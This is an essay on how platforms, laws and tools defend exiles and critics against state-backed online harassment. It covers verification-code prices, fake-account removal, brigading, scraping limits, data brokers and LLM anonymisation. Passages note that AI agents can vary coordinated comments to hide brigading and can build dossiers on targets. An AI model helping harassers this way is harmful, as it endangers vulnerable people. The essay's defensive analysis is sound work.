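Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, to check that a person with a phone is opening the account. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them one at a time. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced a daily index of code prices for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

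| Country of the phone number | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Verification codes for 50 accounts on X, enough to fill one person's replies with abuse, cost about $5. Prices this low do little to deter harassment. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

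Some verification codes don't work, which raises the price of a working account. When researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with codes from one big vendor and over 90% of the time with codes from another. Much of the difference depends on whether the vendor uses physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. If both vendors charged the American average of 26 cents per code, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second. Blocking virtual numbers therefore makes accounts several times more expensive, though still cheap.

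Japan's high price, which the researchers attribute to SIM costs and photo ID rules, gives Japanese users only limited protection, because an operator can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it against someone in Tokyo. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other people can see the number and its country code, so a false identity needs a number from the country it claims. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Phone checks should therefore be more effective against an operative who poses as a fellow exile in Canada than against a crowd of hostile commenters.

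The Cambridge team argues that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation. But if phone companies must record every buyer's identity, the police can look up who owns the number behind an anonymous account, which is a serious drawback for dissidents at home. Banning SIM farms, the banks of cards that produce the codes, avoids this problem. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The ban was set to start six months later, with unlimited fines in England and Wales. Russia's experience suggests that a ban in one country mostly moves the trade elsewhere. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped selling codes for Russian numbers but kept selling codes for numbers from other countries.

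### Keeping fake accounts alive

An operator also has to replace the accounts that platforms delete. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, measured how many fake accounts platforms remove. In late 2025 the researchers bought likes, comments and followers for their own posts, and identified 30,011 fake accounts that supplied them. Five weeks after the purchase, the seven platforms tested had removed an average of 50.4% of these accounts, compared with about 13% in the 2024 test. X had removed 82%, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%.

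This is an improvement, but it adds little to the cost. Someone who loses 820 of 1,000 accounts on X can buy new codes for $82. The accounts in the test were used to sell engagement to many customers, so they were probably easier to detect than an account used only to insult one exile.

Complaints from users achieved much less. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. X removed 2.5%. X's own systems had already caught most of the fakes, so those left to report may have been the hardest to recognise. Even so, an exile who reports an abusive account on X has little reason to expect its removal.

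Accounts with a history are harder to replace than new ones. Instagram, for example, lets users temporarily restrict anyone who began following them within the past week, which would stop a crowd of accounts created to harass them. Operators can respond by preparing accounts in advance. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that someone was probably storing until they looked old enough to use. An agency that plans months ahead can do this too, but a private harasser acting on impulse would have to buy aged accounts.

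Meta took action against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, and estimates that fake accounts still made up 4% to 5% of daily active users. These totals don't show whether the people harassing a particular critic lost their accounts.

### False complaints and pile-ons

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has rules against mass reporting and "brigading", its term for coordinated harassment through large numbers of messages or comments. Meta's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) introduced the rule against brigading. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021), also from Meta, gives as one example a state-sponsored group that uses closed chats to organise mass posting on dissidents' profiles.

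Each comment in a pile-on may be acceptable by itself, so a moderator has to show that people coordinated. In *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), slides for a policy meeting, Meta admitted that it had no broadly accepted way to detect or measure brigading. It also needs additional information or context before it acts against a pile-on. A target rarely has that information, since the organisers' chats are private. AI agents make coordination even harder to show because they can word every comment differently.

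Public data do not show how often these rules help anyone. Meta says it has removed more than 200 networks since 2017, but that total combines covert influence operations, espionage, mass reporting and brigading. ITPro's coverage of an earlier Meta report mentions individual cases, including a mass-reporting network in Indonesia and a brigading network in India. None of the five main sections in Meta's latest threat report is devoted to mass reporting or brigading.

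Platforms can discount false complaints without identifying who organised them. If complaints only put a post in line for review, further complaints have no effect once a reviewer has cleared it. Platforms can also give more weight to complaints from people whose earlier ones were justified. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn users who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, then temporarily stop processing their complaints. According to the European Commission, platforms must also publish how many users they suspend for misusing their services.

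Cheap accounts weaken the EU rule, because an operator can file one complaint from each of 1,000 accounts and no account will be a frequent offender. Giving less weight to complaints from accounts with no track record works better. If a platform gave each of these complaints a hundredth of the normal weight, the 1,000 complaints would count as ten. The operator would need 100,000 accounts for the same effect, and the verification codes for that many accounts on X would cost $10,000 instead of $100.

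Copyright complaints are harder for platforms to discount. American law shields a platform from liability if it promptly takes down material reported as infringing, so its safest course is to remove the material before checking the complaint. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, an August 2026 press release from a group that tracks online censorship, documents dozens of restrictions on accounts connected with protests over a coastal development. Most appear to involve coordinated copyright complaints, sometimes several within minutes. One person who filed complaints reportedly admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency for taking down multiple accounts.

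Contesting a copyright takedown can be dangerous for an exile. Under the US procedure, a user who wants the material restored must submit a counter-notice with their name and address, which the platform forwards to the complainant. An anonymous critic would be giving both to a possible harasser.

Platforms also make mistakes when no organised campaign is involved. About one in ten of Meta's content removals was an error, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who appeal often face another AI system. People in the EU can go to an independent dispute body, but in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content the reviewers need, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). A critic who loses an account just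 before an election or a march may not get it back in time, or at all.

### Making profiles harder to collect

Platforms can slow the first step, gathering traces. They limit how many pages a visitor can open, look for browsing that seems automated, and hide profiles behind a login. Casoria and Romano found that Facebook also randomises parts of its page code and drops posts from the page as the reader scrolls past, so a program can't reliably copy the page in a single pass. But their system still collected volunteers' Facebook and LinkedIn profiles through logged-in sessions.

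The defences work much better against bulk collection than against someone looking for one person. Suppose each account can open 500 profiles a day. Collecting a million profiles would take 100 fake accounts 20 days, while collecting one exile's profile would take a single account less than a minute. Rate limits therefore make it slower and more expensive to search a population for unknown critics, but they hardly affect an agency that already has a critic's name.

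A login wall also lets a platform sue scrapers for breaching its terms, because anyone who logs in has accepted them. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, an American court found that a company had not breached Meta's terms by scraping public pages while logged out, since the terms did not cover logged-out visitors. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter a police ministry, though it may deter a commercial scraper with assets in California.

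Researchers bear much of the burden of these restrictions. X sells access to its data in paid tiers, and TikTok opens its research interface only to vetted academics in the United States and Europe. A study on the scale of Pan and Siegel's, which analysed over 300 million tweets, would be much harder to do today. In 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok restricts researchers' access too much.

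Activists can also set off the defences by accident. On 17 October 2026, Meta took down the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, during a nationwide day of protest, when the organisers most needed it. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) quotes a company spokesman who apologised for the error and said that a Claude tool had opened profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts that resembled bot traffic. But *Tell Meta*, a petition by the campaign group Free Press, links the outage to what it considers a pattern of yielding to government pressure.

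### Cutting off the supply of data

Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, can supply details a target has never posted, including a home address or a phone's movements. Since January 2026, California's Delete Act has let residents send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website called DROP. Jackson (2026) reports in *California's Privacy Delete Button* that there are more than 600 registered brokers and that the request takes effect again every 45 days. Before DROP, people had to contact each broker separately, and reporters found 35 brokers that had hidden their deletion pages from Google's search results.

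Brokers have had to process the deletion requests since 1 August, though CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)* says updates on a request can take up to 90 days to appear. By July more than 300,000 Californians had signed up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). That is less than 1% of the state's population, but an exile can benefit even if no one else signs up, because the request removes their own entry.

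The law also requires brokers to disclose whether they shared data in the past year with China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some registrations contain false information, for which the fine is $200 a day. Fines of this size may not worry a large broker. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia company that registered late agreed to pay $36,400, which equals 182 days at that rate.

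Two federal measures restrict the sale itself. A 2024 law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, bars brokers from transferring sensitive data about people in the United States to the same four countries or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 adds Cuba and Venezuela and covers more kinds of deals, but only above certain volumes, such as precise location data from more than 1,000 devices. Data on a single dissident falls below that threshold, so the 2024 law matters more here. An intermediary in a third country could still buy the data and hide who wants it. The Justice Department rule requires American sellers to forbid such resale in their contracts, but this helps only if someone checks that buyers comply.

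These measures do not remove data that criminals have already stolen and circulated, and deletion requests do not erase public records such as voter lists. Sellers like i-Soon, which had a $278,000 collection of the personal information behind social media accounts, do not answer such requests. Californian law does not help an exile in Berlin, though European privacy law gives them deletion rights of their own. The state they fled also has its own files, including school records, old addresses and the names of their relatives.

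### Warning the target

Some companies tell people that a state may be trying to break into their accounts or devices. Apple has sent such notices since 2021 to users in more than 150 countries. It does not name the attacker or explain what prompted the notice, because the explanation could help attackers avoid detection. Google has warned users about government-backed attacks since 2012 and sends the warnings in batches so that attackers cannot work out which action Google detected.

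A warning is most useful when the recipient can do something about the attack. WhatsApp recently found about 200 users, mainly in Italy, who had apparently installed a fake version of its app made by an Italian spyware company. Meta says WhatsApp logged them out, alerted them and encouraged them to switch to the real app. Someone who learns that an agency has a dossier on them can't solve the problem by removing an app.

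An AI company often cannot reach a target who is not its customer, but it may know the target's username on another platform because the operator typed it into a request. The company could pass the username to that platform, which could warn the target through its own system. The two companies would need to agree on how much evidence justifies a warning, since the platform could not see the conversation that prompted it.

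Platforms also offer protective settings, which mostly affect the contact step. WhatsApp's Strict Account Settings silence unknown callers, block attachments from strangers and limit who can add the user to groups. WhatsApp also warns people about suspicious attempts to link another device to their account, which can give an attacker access to their messages. Strict settings suit someone who talks mainly to people they know, but a journalist who depends on documents from strangers would lose sources by using them. The settings also offer little protection from an operative who has already won the target's trust, because they mainly restrict strangers.

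### Leaving fewer clues

Targets can use language models to find and remove clues before they post. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, by Staab and other researchers, adapts their earlier work on inferring personal traits to protect writers. One model guesses the author's traits from a draft and explains which passages revealed them. Another rewrites those passages, and the process repeats. For example, a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", which suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, could become a complaint about a slow intersection. In tests on 13 models, the method protected authors better than commercial anonymising tools and kept more of the text useful. In a study with 50 people, participants preferred its rewritten texts.

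Removing names alone protects people much less than rewriting the text does. In Wen and Li's study, agents still identified most of the people in interviews with the names masked. But rewriting also has limits. Rewriting tools usually check one text at a time, while an agent can combine clues from a hundred texts that each seem harmless. Rewriting can't remove copies that others have already made of a post, and the writer's model may miss a clue that a stronger model will later detect. Writers who use an online service also have to trust the company with their original text, although running an open-weight model on their own computer avoids this.

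A writer cannot remove some identifying details without defeating the purpose of the message. A former guard who describes abuses in a prison has to say which prison and roughly when, and only a few dozen people may have worked there. False details could mislead the police, but they would make the testimony worthless and might direct suspicion at someone else.

In an exposure audit, the user has an agent profile them from public information, as an attacker would, and then deletes or changes what it finds. Casoria and Romano designed their system partly for this purpose and tried it on 14 cybersecurity professionals, who rated the accuracy of its inferences about them 4.73 out of 5 on average. It also predicted, significantly better than chance, which personalised approaches each of them would find most appealing. An exile could use such a prediction to learn which kind of message to distrust.

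Miyamoto and colleagues use the audit to screen email. Their agents compile public information about a professor, work out who might impersonate whom, and write a defence profile that another agent consults when a message arrives. If a supposed research partner sends a request about a real grant, for example, the agent might advise the professor to confirm it through another channel. They have run only a preliminary test, so it is unclear how many attacks the system would stop. Anyone who stole the profile would also have a ready-made dossier on the target, so a target should keep it off shared accounts and delete it when it is no longer needed.

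These methods can help someone who runs an anonymous account or has only attended a few demonstrations. But a public campaigner needs a name, a face and a way for strangers to get in touch. If campaigners posted less, stopped announcing events and avoided interviews, there would be less material for a dossier, but the government would also get much of what it wanted. They can more realistically protect facts such as their home address, their children's school and the names of relatives who still live under the government they criticise.

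### What host governments can do

Police in the country where an exile lives can respond to threats in ways that no company can. British police, for instance, have a duty to warn a person when they learn of a real and immediate threat to that person's life. Such a warning does little about steady harassment that falls short of a threat to life, and it depends on the exile trusting the police enough to cooperate.

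Governments can also sanction companies that sell surveillance, which may cut them off from banks and suppliers. Meta found that the spyware company Intellexa and its subsidiary Cytrox kept testing their products on its platforms despite international sanctions, and that other vendors that had been sanctioned or sued came back under new names. Meta concludes more generally that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", though it raises the vendors' costs.

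Prosecutors rarely reach the officials who direct a campaign. The 34 Chinese police officers whom the United States charged in 2023 are still at large, and while they stay in China the charges do little more than make foreign travel risky. Prosecutors have a better chance of reaching people in the host country who follow a target, photograph a house or look up an address in an official database. Language models cannot do most of this work, so a state that loses these helpers has to find and pay new ones.
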